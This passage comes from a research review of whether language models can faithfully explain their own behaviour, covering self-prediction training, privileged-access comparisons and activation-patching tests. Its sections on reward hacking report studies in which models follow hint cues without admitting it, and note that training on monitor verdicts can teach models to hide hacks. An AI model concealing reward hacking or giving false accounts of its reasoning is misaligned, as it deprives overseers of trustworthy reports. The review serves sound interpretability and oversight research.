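Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights of 50 decision-makers and tested them on the other 50. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. But as they describe the procedure, they measured the models' choices only before this training. The higher correlations are therefore closer to Orig scores than to Self scores, and would not show whether learning to report had changed the choices.

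The training also improved reports about 100 decision-makers whose preferences the researchers had never trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model without special training probably chooses condos by common sense, so it will be roughly right about itself if it reports common-sense weights. Even for the random weights, Plunkett and colleagues say that fine-tuning on choices may also have instilled a disposition to give accurate reports, without the model examining anything internal.

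*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* repeats the experiment on Qwen3 models and finds that a model's behaviour can change well before its reports become accurate. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the learned and intended weights already correlated at 0.82 by training step 1,000, but the learned and reported weights correlated at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example involved a report. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model also came to report its preferences accurately, but without the same delay. A single test soon after a change in behaviour could therefore miss an ability that appears with more of the same training.

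### Admissions before reinforcement learning

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger change in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B to say when a cue had influenced its answer, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow cues almost every time.

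The training examples for verbalisation fine-tuning came from exam questions on which a cue changed the model's answer but the model did not say so in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 took the reasoning the model had written when the cue was absent, and edited it to attribute the answer to the cue and end with the cued answer. The fine-tuning used two of seven cues: a black square beside an option, and a forced first answer that the model then had to reason about. During reinforcement learning, 90% of the questions had a cue pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned a reward for choosing that answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

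The main measure is the share of all responses that follow a cue without admitting it:

$$(1 - \text{share of influenced answers with an admission}) \times \text{share of answers that the cue influences}$$

Turpin and colleagues compared the method with no preparation, and with consistency training, which teaches the model to ignore cues. These are the averages for the five cues that they left out of the preparation:

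| Preparation | Admissions before reinforcement learning | Admissions afterward | Undetected hacks afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues at least 99% of the time. Consistency training worked at first, but the reward later reversed its effect, and the resulting model almost never reported following the cues.

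The 94% is weaker evidence of accurate explanations than it seems, because when cues determine nearly every answer, a model can be right by always mentioning them, and this model almost always did. Turpin and colleagues checked for false admissions with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influenced answers where the model admits influence and the share of uninfluenced answers where it doesn't. A model that always admits influence scores 50%. The prepared model started at 68%, reached 77% partway through reinforcement learning, and fell to 57% near the end. Its admissions tracked which answers the cues had influenced for a while, but by the end it was largely admitting influence whether or not there had been any.

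The admissions also became less specific. Before reinforcement learning, most gave both the cued answer and the answer the model would have chosen without the cue. Afterward, most mentioned only the cue and the answer it suggested. A reader would know to be suspicious but could not give the letter the hint question asks for.

Verbalisation fine-tuning still worked well for catching reward hacking. In another run, Turpin and colleagues left three cues out of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model's reliance on them still rose to 72%, but its responses acknowledged this in 74% of cases. Undetected hacks made up 15% of its responses, compared with 63% for the model without any preparation. The fine-tuning lowered accuracy on questions without cues from 73% to 70%. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was about 63% with the fine-tuning and 65% without any preparation.

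### Order, regularisation and the size of the change

| Study | Order of training | Penalty for changing behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Self-prediction, then 1,000 new answers | None reported | Scored only where behaviour changed |
| Guo and colleagues | Both at once | KL penalty on the task with explanations | Moderate on existing tasks, entirely new answers on invented ones |
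| Plunkett and colleagues | 5,000 choices, then reports | None reported | New preferences, close to the intended ones |
| Turpin and colleagues | Admissions, then reinforcement learning | Very small KL penalty | Influence of held-out cues from about 10% to at least 99% |

If a model is trained to explain itself first and fine-tuned to behave differently afterwards, it may forget what it learned in the first stage. Binder and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning on more than 1,000 new answers made models lose the ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this loss, but the team left those examples out to keep the experiment simple. Guo and colleagues' design includes this kind of protection because explanation training continues throughout, but it does not show whether explanations would still match the model's behaviour if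 a customer fine-tuned the finished model on other data.

The need for regularisation may also depend on whether the model's behaviour changes during or after explanation training. When Guo and colleagues trained on explanations with no penalty, the explanations fitted the base model's behaviour better than the current model's. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, the model's self-predictions favoured its new behaviour without any reported penalty. The results possibly differ because Guo and colleagues kept training on the base model's labels while the behaviour drifted, whereas Binder and colleagues' second stage used new answers without outdated self-predictions. Guo and colleagues used the penalty in all their experiments with added data, so repeating one without it would help show whether the order matters.

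Explanations do not always follow changes in behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, the trained Qwen2.5 72B still described its earlier behaviour better than its current behaviour. The studies measure change in different ways, so it is unclear how large a change explanations can follow. Fine-tuning copies of one model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 new answers, and computing Self and Orig each time, would help show this.

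### Training that also favours concealment

The training that changed the models' behaviour in these experiments did not reward false explanations. Turpin and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, and the choices in Plunkett and colleagues' data had no bearing on how the model should describe them. Ordinary post-training may favour false explanations. If people give higher ratings to answers that don't admit to copying a hint, training could make a model follow hints more and mention them less.

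Turpin and colleagues warn against training a model directly on the verdicts of a monitor that reads its reasoning, because earlier work found that models then learn to hide reward hacking instead of stopping it. Guo and colleagues say it is unknown whether their models' explanations would stay faithful if the models learned to deceive. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some encouraging evidence from a different method, a LoRA adapter that gets models to report behaviours they learned in training, including some they had been trained not to disclose.

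Researchers could test this directly with Hint-MMLU. For a few subjects, they could add examples in which the model follows the hint and then denies that it mattered, while continuing ordinary explanation training on other subjects. A control model would get the same examples without the denials. If only the first model's explanations became less accurate on subjects neither model had trained on, the cause would be the rewarded denials and not the change in behaviour.

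## Comparisons with other models trained on the same labels

If a model's explanations change with its behaviour, they must draw on something that its training labels do not contain. The model might still have no advantage over an outsider, because the new behaviour may be easy to guess from the text of the question. Binder and colleagues devised the usual test for this advantage. Researchers collect labels about model A, train both A and a different model B on them, then ask both about A's behaviour on new inputs. If A does better than B, it counts as having privileged access.

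### Why the test runs in both directions

A could outperform B simply because it is the better learner, so researchers repeat the test with labels about B. If A is just the better learner, it should outperform B again. If both models have privileged access, each should outperform the other on questions about itself.

When skill and privileged access simply add up, averaging the two results separates them. Write $\mathrm{EM}(X \to Y)$ for the score of explainer $X$ on questions about $Y$, after training on labels about $Y$. The average self-advantage is

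$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{EM}(A \to A) - \mathrm{EM}(B \to A) + \mathrm{EM}(B \to B) - \mathrm{EM}(A \to B)\big]$$

Any difference in skill raises A's lead in one direction and lowers B's lead by the same amount in the other, so it cancels. These are the main published scores, in per cent:

| Study and task | Model explained | Its own score | Other model's score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, properties of short answers | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) | 16.7 |
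| | GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 12.8 |
| Li and colleagues, hints | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 25.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen3-8B) | 7.1 |
| Li and colleagues, activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 9.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen3-8B) | 6.9 |
| Binder and colleagues, "Are you sure?" | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5 | 76.5 (GPT-4o) | −2.0 |

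On hints, the average self-advantage is 16.2 points. Qwen's lead is larger, at 25.3 points, because Qwen also seems to be the better explainer, by about 9 points. This split between self-advantage and explaining ability is rough because the two models received differently worded hints, but Qwen's lead alone would have made privileged access look much stronger than it is.

If A outperforms B, A used something that B could not get from the labels and inputs. This does not show that A monitors its own processing, because self-simulation would be enough to explain the result.

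Suppose each model reports the answer it would give. A is then nearly always right about itself, while B is right about A only when the two would behave alike, so A's lead equals the rate at which they behave differently. If they behave alike on 95% of questions, the lead cannot exceed 5 points. A tie can therefore mean that the models are too similar. It can also mean that both can infer the answer from the text, or that neither has learned the task.

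### Where models explain themselves better

Binder and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama predict details of their own and each other's answers, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, although GPT-4o was more capable overall. Learning to predict itself had slightly changed Llama's behaviour, so they trained GPT-4o on this changed behaviour, which should have helped GPT-4o predict Llama. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

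More data would probably not have closed the gap. With training sets ranging from 1,000 to 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000.

They also found that models trained on their own behaviour were better at predicting probabilities that the labels did not include. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second character is "a" 70% of the time. The training labels gave only the most likely character, but the self-trained model's predictions came close to such proportions. On one task, the average error in the probabilities was 23.0 percentage points before training, 8.7 after training on the model's own behaviour and 21.3 for a model trained on another model's behaviour. This is hard to explain as learning from the labels. Llama had the advantage for first words and second characters, but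 not when asked whether its choice would fit a described ethical stance or be among certain options.

Li and colleagues found an advantage for models explaining themselves on three kinds of question. On questions about hints, Qwen did better than Llama at predicting both Qwen's answer letter (90.6% against 71.6%) and whether Qwen's answer would change (an F1 of 87.0% against 70.5%).

In activation patching, researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another. For example, they might copy it from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of" and check whether the answer is still France. The explainer receives the copied activation and predicts the result. Qwen again predicted Qwen's results better than Llama did, but much of its lead did not depend on access to the activation. A version of Qwen trained without the activation still scored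 59.9%, while Llama scored 54.1% with it. Information about how Qwen tends to complete such sentences apparently helped more than the activation did.

For feature descriptions, the explainer receives a direction in the target's activations and says what kind of text makes it active. Li and colleagues trained several explainers on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how closely each one's activations resembled the target's on the same text:

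| Explainer | Similarity of activations | Description score, held-out features | Description score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The two score columns use different scales, but the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as the target on both, so closely related models share the advantage. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, its instruction-tuned version scored higher than Gemma-2-9B itself (57.1 against 43.5). An unrelated model is also at a disadvantage because it has to learn to read vectors in another model's format.

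### Where they do not

Binder and colleagues also had models predict whether a model would change its answer if the user followed up with "Are you sure?" Llama 70B was right about itself 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time, both well above the 50% baseline. They also report no advantage for self-prediction when the models predicted whether a stated opinion would sway an answer, which is closer to the hint task, but they give no figures.

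*Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen and colleagues, reports that neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explained itself better than the other model explained it. The researchers trained both models, the same pair that Li and colleagues used, on 23,944 yes-or-no questions about one of them, then did the same with questions about the other. Each question describes an edit to a real prompt and asks whether it would change a particular behaviour. The test used about 1,500 new questions about Qwen and 1,400 about Llama.

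### How similar the other model should be

Binder and colleagues chose models that behaved differently so that a self-advantage could appear. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that this makes a win for model A ambiguous. Models from different developers differ in training data and in what they learn easily, so model B may predict A's behavior less accurately than A does simply because B is a different sort of model. Song and colleagues argue that the best comparison for A is the model most closely related to it.

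They tested 21 open models without any fine-tuning. For two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each, and separately asked the model which was better English. A model that can report on itself should give answers that fit its own probabilities better than those of a close relative. For every pair of models, they computed the correlation $r_{AB}$ between A's answers and B's probabilities, and fitted

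$$r_{AB} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\mathrm{similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\,\mathbf{1}[A = B]$$

Privileged access would make $\beta_2$ positive, because a model's answers would predict its own probabilities better than similarity alone would explain. No such effect appeared. A model's answers fitted its own probabilities no better than they fitted the probabilities of other models in its family, including copies trained from a different random start. The fit differed significantly only for unrelated models. A second experiment gave the same result when models judged which of two words better continues a sentence.

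This is a good control, and it calls into question what a win over an unrelated model shows. It does not refute the results for trained models, because untrained models also predicted themselves poorly in Binder and colleagues' experiment, where only GPT-4o did slightly better than always giving the most common answer. To answer the objection, researchers could train a close relative of A on A's labels. Li and colleagues did this for feature descriptions, and the relative tied with the original model. On hints, the nearest equivalent is Guo and colleagues' second explainer, which did worse than its target, although training had already made the target different from the base model they shared.

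### Controls without a second trained model

Some studies have looked for simpler ways to match a model's reports about itself. In one of the experiments that Singh and colleagues re-examined, a text contradicts something the model knows, for example by placing the capital of France in Rome. The researchers who designed it measured the strength of each belief inside the model, sorted the results into three levels and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the representations of the two names, "France" and "Rome", from before the model had processed them in context:

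| Model and belief | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, what it knows | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, what the text claims | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, what it knows | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, what the text claims | 42% | 50% |

The classifier could learn from up to 450 examples, while the model saw 30 in its prompt, so the comparison is not a fair test of which learns better. It does show that the labels were predictable from the names alone, and the model's success is therefore not evidence that it has access to its own beliefs.

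Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which researchers add a concept directly to a model's activations and ask whether it detects the change. The text does not reveal the change, so success does require internal information. They added trials in which the prompt instead told the model to be obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported that their activations had been tampered with in these trials too, and could not reliably tell the two cases apart when given both as options. They may have detected only that something was unusual. A model can therefore have information that an outsider lacks and still misdescribe its source.

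In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspection if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. In response, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They compare such a self-report to that of a patient who reads a thermometer and announces a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

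Their example is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model's words are sampled. They asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to write a sentence and say whether the temperature was high or low. Whatever the setting, the models nearly always said "high" after writing a deliberately crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. In a second study, the models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, and did no better than chance on either. But models are unlikely to have privileged access to their temperature, because sampling software normally applies it after the network has computed its word probabilities. The network therefore has no direct information about it.

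The compute condition matters more for the hint task. An outsider can get the answer with near certainty by running the model once with the hint and once without, which takes about as much compute as asking the model to explain itself. A model could therefore beat every other trained model at this task and still fail Song and colleagues' standard. Their standard is suited to testing whether self-reports save any work, while Binder and colleagues' test is more useful for finding out where the information in a report comes from.

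Blandfort and Pawar used other models as a control in a study of 12 model configurations and nine behavioural evaluations. Untrained models saw the exact test questions and predicted how often they would behave in a certain way. Their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.24, while the average of what the other models said about themselves correlated with it at 0.35. This comparison favours the other models because averaging removes noise. A fairer comparison is between how well a single model's predictions fit its own behaviour and how well they fit another model's, and they fit its own better by only 0.02. Mayne and colleagues did find a small but consistent advantage in untrained models' explanations. Hidden reasoning, which only the model itself can see, could account for some of it, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering.

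### What could explain the conflict

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable, which fits these results. It is less clear what distinguishes those tasks from others, but five differences between the studies may be relevant.

Similarity between models is the best-tested of the possible explanations. In addition to the comparison of related models, Li and colleagues changed similarity directly. They gave Llama-3.1-70B a layer to translate the smaller model's activations, and either initialized the layer randomly or trained it beforehand to align the two models. Aligning them first raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on held-out features from 63.9 to 74.1, so similarity affects how well one model explains another's features. But similarity cannot explain why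 Li and colleagues found an advantage on hints while Karvonen and colleagues found none on prompt edits, because both studies used the same two models.

The training method probably does not explain the lack of an advantage either. Karvonen and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA adapters, but Binder and colleagues found a clear advantage for Llama with rank 32. Binder and colleagues also used the same procedure for tasks where they found an advantage and tasks where they did not. Karvonen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen with a KL penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and its predictions did not improve. This suggests that behavioural drift was not hiding an advantage by making the labels out of date.

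Karvonen and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that their varied questions may need more data because a model has to learn the target's general habits before it can add any private knowledge. In Li and colleagues' feature-description task, however, self-knowledge helped most when data were scarce. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama had reached 71% of its final score on its own held-out features, while Qwen had reached 35% of its lower final score.

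The kind of question looks more important. The clearest advantages appear when the model has to name something specific, such as a letter, and the ties appear when it answers yes or no. Li and colleagues' scores for explaining Llama fit this pattern, with Llama leading Qwen by 7.5 points on the letter but by only 2.9 on whether the answer would change. However, Qwen's leads in explaining itself were 19.0 and 16.5 points on the same two questions, so a yes-or-no question does not always remove the advantage.

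The remaining explanation, which I think is the most plausible, is how much an outsider can learn from the text, although no study has isolated this factor.

In Karvonen and colleagues' study, the explainer is shown what the target did and only has to predict the effect of an edit. In Li and colleagues' hint task, it is shown the question but not the target's answer, so an outsider has to predict both answers. Karvonen and colleagues also kept only edits that changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points or by at most 15. This gives clean labels but removes the close cases, where a model's slight preference decides the outcome and an outsider has little evidence to predict it from. All their trained models performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target and only read the transcript.

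Sycophancy also seems fairly predictable from other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models abandon correct answers under pressure in different exam subjects, and the target model's behaviour correlated at 0.67 with the average of the other models. If responses to "Are you sure?" follow a similar pattern, GPT-4o could predict Llama's well without privileged information about it.

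A small experiment could test this explanation by repeating Li and colleagues' hint comparison three times, in both directions each time. The first version would keep the original setup, the second would show the explainer the target's answer with the hint, and the third would use only questions on which the target's preference is strong. If the self-advantage shrank in the last two versions, the two studies would no longer conflict.

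### A different question from Self against Orig

Tests of privileged access compare explainers, while tests of introspective coupling compare targets, so a model can pass either and fail the other. The two are easy to confuse because both seem to show that a model has self-knowledge.

Suppose training makes a model refuse every request that mentions medicine, and its explanations change to match. Self is then higher than Orig, but this coupling would not involve privileged access, because another model trained on examples of the new behaviour would soon learn the same rule and could explain the first model just as well.

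The reverse can happen when a model drifts during training but still reproduces its old labels. Its weights may retain enough of its former preferences to predict the base model's answers to new questions better than any outside model could. It would then have privileged access to its former behaviour, and Orig would be higher than Self.

The 25.3-point lead that Li and colleagues found is in explaining how Qwen behaved before training, so it does not distinguish these cases. Scoring the same explanations against the trained Qwen's behaviour would show whether the lead carries over.

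Testing privileged access to current behaviour requires labels from the trained model. Training that model on its new labels would change it again, so the two explainers cannot learn from identical, up-to-date labels. Binder and colleagues accepted a small mismatch by giving only the outsider the newer labels. A strong KL penalty would instead keep the old labels almost entirely true, but it would also leave too few changed answers for a useful comparison of Self with Orig.

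## Interventions on the model's internal activations

If a model's explanations match its behaviour, the same internal computation may produce both, or the model may have learned a separate computation that usually produces matching explanations. Self and Orig can't distinguish these cases because they compare only what the model writes. Guo and colleagues therefore altered the model's internal state partway through a run and checked whether its answer and explanation changed together.

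### Activation patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Activation patching, whose results Li and colleagues trained models to predict, copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts about landmarks:

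1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the destination prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activation at one layer and token with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish, and see how far its output has moved from "Rome" toward "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

If overwriting one activation makes the model answer "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The test can't find activations that only cause the model to name a place, because both prompts require a place as the answer.

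To measure the movement, researchers use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Subtracting one answer's logit from another's shows which answer the model prefers and by how much. With $\ell$ for this difference, the normalised logit difference is

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{destination}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{destination}}}$$

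The ratio is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if the patch fully reproduces the source run's preference. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, calls the same kind of ratio "faithfulness", although it does not measure whether an explanation is true.

Suppose the source is the running example, where the model answers A with the hint and B without it. The destination is a different question with the same hint, which the model ignores, answering C either way. These numbers are invented:

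| Preference measured | Source run | Destination run | Patched run | NLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: A minus C | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 / 6.0 = 0.40 |
| Explanation: "would change" minus "would remain unchanged" | 3.0 | −5.0 | −2.6 | 2.4 / 8.0 = 0.30 |

The patch moves the answer 40% of the way to the source and the explanation 30% of the way. The model now answers A, but it still explains that its answer would not change. A patch can therefore shift both preferences by similar amounts and still flip only one output.

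### The correlation between the two effects

Guo and colleagues built pairs of this kind from Hint-MMLU. A question about the hint begins with the same text as the ordinary prompt, so they could apply the same patch to both. They patched many layers at the token positions around the hint. For each position, they averaged the effects over pairs, then correlated the effects on the answer with the effects on the explanation.

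| Model | Correlation | Explanation ability |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised | 0.89 | Self above Orig |
| Unregularised | 0.53 | Orig above Self |
| Base | 0.20 | Very little |

The largest effects in the regularised model were about 0.4. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same activations for its answers and its explanations.

The correlation of 0.89 is across locations in the network, with effects averaged over questions. Suppose that, at one location, the patch moves only the answer in half of the pairs and only the explanation in the other half, by 0.8 each time. Both average effects are then 0.4. If patches elsewhere do nothing, the correlation is 1, even though no patch moved both outputs in the same pair. The real data are unlikely to be this extreme, but correlating the effects question by question would show whether the answer and explanation move together, without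 any new runs.

### Shared text or shared computation

These models process text from left to right, so each activation depends only on the text up to and including its token. If the ordinary prompt and the question about the hint begin with the same text, their activations over that text are also the same. Patching those activations may therefore change the model's answers to both, even if it produces the two answers in different ways.

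The other two models make some simple explanations of the 0.89 correlation less likely. They had the same shared text, so shared text alone does not produce a correlation that high. General damage from patching probably doesn't either, because it should also have produced a high correlation in the base model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive. In the worked example, a patch that left the model with no preference would bring both logit differences to zero, so it would score 0.33 on the answer and 0.63 on the explanation.

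Neither model is a perfect control. The base model can hardly do the explanation task, so there is little reason to expect its explanations to depend on whatever drives its answers. The unregularised model can do the task, but its behaviour drifted mostly in how it reacts to hints. If it now ignores many of them, patches near the hint will change its answers less, while its explanations still describe the base model's reaction. The drop to 0.53 may therefore reflect the same reversal of Self and Orig, measured in a different way.

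The regularised model may still use the same information twice and process it separately each time. Any accurate explanation of a hint's influence has to depend on whatever determines that influence, so some correlation would be likely even without shared computation.

The patches are also broad. The paired questions differ in everything except the hint, so a copied activation could carry information about the question's subject or difficulty as well as the model's inclination to follow the hint. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that plain fine-tuning on self-reports can lead to "causal bypass", where the report relies on signals that correlate with an internal state rather than on the state itself. An explanation based on the question's difficulty would be an example, and these patches could change it too. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend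 using prompts that differ only narrowly to find out what a component tracks. Here, that could mean using one question with two wordings of the hint, only one of which the model follows.

In an earlier study, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) patched activations in Gemma 2 models that had no explanation training. They mapped the effects on the answer and on a free-text explanation across layers and tokens, then computed the cosine similarity of the two maps. On a task about illogical sentences, the 27B chat model scored 0.61 when they combined the layers and compared only tokens, and 0.46 when they combined the tokens and compared only layers. The token score was higher in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, so the effects on answers and explanations were usually more similar across tokens than across layers. If the 0.89 correlation also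 came mostly from token positions, it would be weaker evidence of shared computation.

Studying the computation after the shared text would give stronger evidence. Path patching limits a patch's effect to one later component, so researchers could use it to check whether the same components produce both outputs. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses roughly this level of detail to study a different ability, in which models report concepts that researchers have inserted into their activations. It identifies a small circuit of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that appears in three model families. Guo and colleagues have not identified such a circuit for trained explanations, and they describe their mechanistic account as far from complete.

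### The answer without the hint

The main analysis measured the answer with the hint, but the explanation "would change to B" also depends on the answer without it, so Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with that answer. Because the prompt for that answer has no hint, they patched the last 10 tokens instead. These tokens differ between the ordinary prompt and the question about the hint, which makes the results noisier.

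The largest effects fell to about 0.2. In the regularised model, the effects on the answer and the explanation correlated when activations were patched from a question where removing the hint changes the answer into one where it doesn't. They did not correlate when the patch went in the opposite direction. The unregularised model showed no significant correlation in either direction.

Guo and colleagues do not explain this asymmetry. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two directions of patching often give different results. For example, if an output needs two components, disrupting either one can break the output, but restoring only one cannot repair it.

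The asymmetry might also come from how the labels work. In the main analysis, the explanation score measures whether the model predicts a change and ignores the letter. Suppose the follow-up used the same score, and that each patch moves the answer without the hint to the source's answer but leaves the answer with the hint alone:

| Direction of the patch | Destination's answers (with hint, without) | After the patch | True explanation |
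|---|---|---|---|
| Changed into unchanged | C, C | C, B | "unchanged from C" becomes "change to B" |
| Unchanged into changed | A, B | A, C | "change to B" becomes "change to C" |

When the patch goes from an unchanged question into a changed one, even a perfectly faithful explanation would predict a change, so its score should not move. The missing correlation would then be weak evidence about whether the explanation depends on the model's answer. Measuring the logits of the letter in the explanation would test this, because the preference should move from B toward C if the explanation does depend on the answer.

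### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggested that their results come from self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the answer it would give and then reports on it. In their example, the model has to name the second character of what it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". One layer might represent "Fuji" and a later layer might represent "u", and the model writes only "u".

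Their evidence for this is indirect. The trained models successfully predicted probabilities that their labels did not include, and they failed where simulation should be hardest. They did no better than always guessing the most common reply when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story or the length of their response. A model that has to reply immediately probably can't compose a whole review internally first.

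Blandfort and Pawar use a similar idea to explain why training on properties of single replies did not improve a model's descriptions of its general behaviour. They suggest that a property of the next reply is already present in the activations that produce it, so fine-tuning only has to connect that property to the model's report. In their account, no single run represents how often the model would say yes across many situations. They present this as a hypothesis and did not examine any activations.

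For the hint question, self-simulation would take more steps, because the model must compute two answers and compare them. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that models solve chains of lookups by computing the intermediate results layer by layer, and argues that longer chains therefore need deeper models. The experiments used simple classifiers to detect each intermediate result in the activations, then patching with activations from other runs to test whether the model relied on that result.

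Researchers could do the same for trained explanations. In the running example, they would look for B in the activations before the model writes its explanation, and replace it with C. If the model is simulating itself, the explanation should switch to "would change to C". The follow-up by Guo and colleagues comes closest to this test, but its results were much weaker than those of their main analysis.

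Guo and colleagues suggest that high learning rates make explanations rely on the mechanisms that produce answers. Measuring the patching correlation at each of their six learning rates would also test this. If they are right, the correlation should rise with the learning rate.

Singh and colleagues argue that to show a model monitors itself, researchers would need to find a monitoring process separable from the computation it monitors. If a model's explanations reuse the computation behind its answers, there is less reason to think such a process exists. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes earlier self-prediction results to a model's privileged access to its own learned abstractions, which need not involve explicit awareness of its own processing.

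### Predictions by a model without explanation training

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied why a model's predictions of what it would conclude after reasoning can be closer to its actual conclusions than its immediate answers are. They looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B, which they had not trained to explain itself. They gave the model ethical dilemmas with two options. In one prompt, they asked it to state immediately how likely it was to choose each option. In the other, they asked it to predict, without reasoning first, the probabilities it would give after reasoning step by step.

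The logit lens turns the activation at the last token into logits after each layer, as if that layer were the final one. In a sample dilemma, it showed that the run in which the model answered immediately and the run in which it predicted its conclusion diverged at layer 60, near the end of the network. Attention, the weighting that determines how much information the model takes from each earlier token, was more evenly spread at that layer in the prediction run. Replacing the attention pattern in the immediate-answer run with the one from the prediction run accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the runs.

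Naphade and colleagues call this spreading "attention diffusion" and conjecture that it leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. Across dilemmas, the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when they are more evenly spread, was on average 0.53 higher in the prediction runs. (One sentence in the paper has the direction reversed.)

Patching explains 23.9% of the difference on the sample dilemma, leaving about three quarters unexplained. The model's attention could also be more spread out when it is asked for a prediction simply because that prompt has longer instructions, and so more tokens to attend to. Adding neutral instructions of the same length to the other prompt would show how much this matters.

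These results have little bearing on trained explanations. They describe how the model processes two different prompts, but Naphade and colleagues did not test whether the activations behind the prediction also drive the conclusion the model reaches after reasoning, and they did not ask the model what influenced its answer.

Another experiment in the same paper is more relevant because it involves fine-tuning. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use a word from a set of 50 random labels as the first or second word of each reply. The model learned to name the right word when asked what its first or second word would be, although no training example had asked it about itself. They suggest that the model learns to give the trained reply both to the prompt and to a question about the prompt.

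This could account for accurate explanations of the invented questions that Guo and colleagues used in training, but not of the ones they held out.

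## Training that rewards agreement directly

In Guo and colleagues' main experiments, every label described the base model, so agreement between a model's explanations and its current behaviour was a side effect of training. Other researchers train for agreement directly, either by building training targets from the model's own behaviour or by rewarding explanations that fit it.

This makes a higher score harder to interpret, because an explanation can come to match behaviour in several ways. Suppose the model in the running example answers A with the hint and B without it, but says it would still answer A without the hint. Any of the changes below would make its explanation true.

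| What training changes | Answer with the hint | Answer without it | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | B | unchanged from A (false) |
| The explanation | A | B | would change to B |
| The answer without the hint | A | A | unchanged from A |
| The response to hints, and the explanation | B | B | unchanged from B |

The second row is the only one where the model has learned to describe what it already did. In the third, it has made a false statement true by changing its answer. In the last, its behavior has become simpler, and always predicting no change would be enough to produce agreement.

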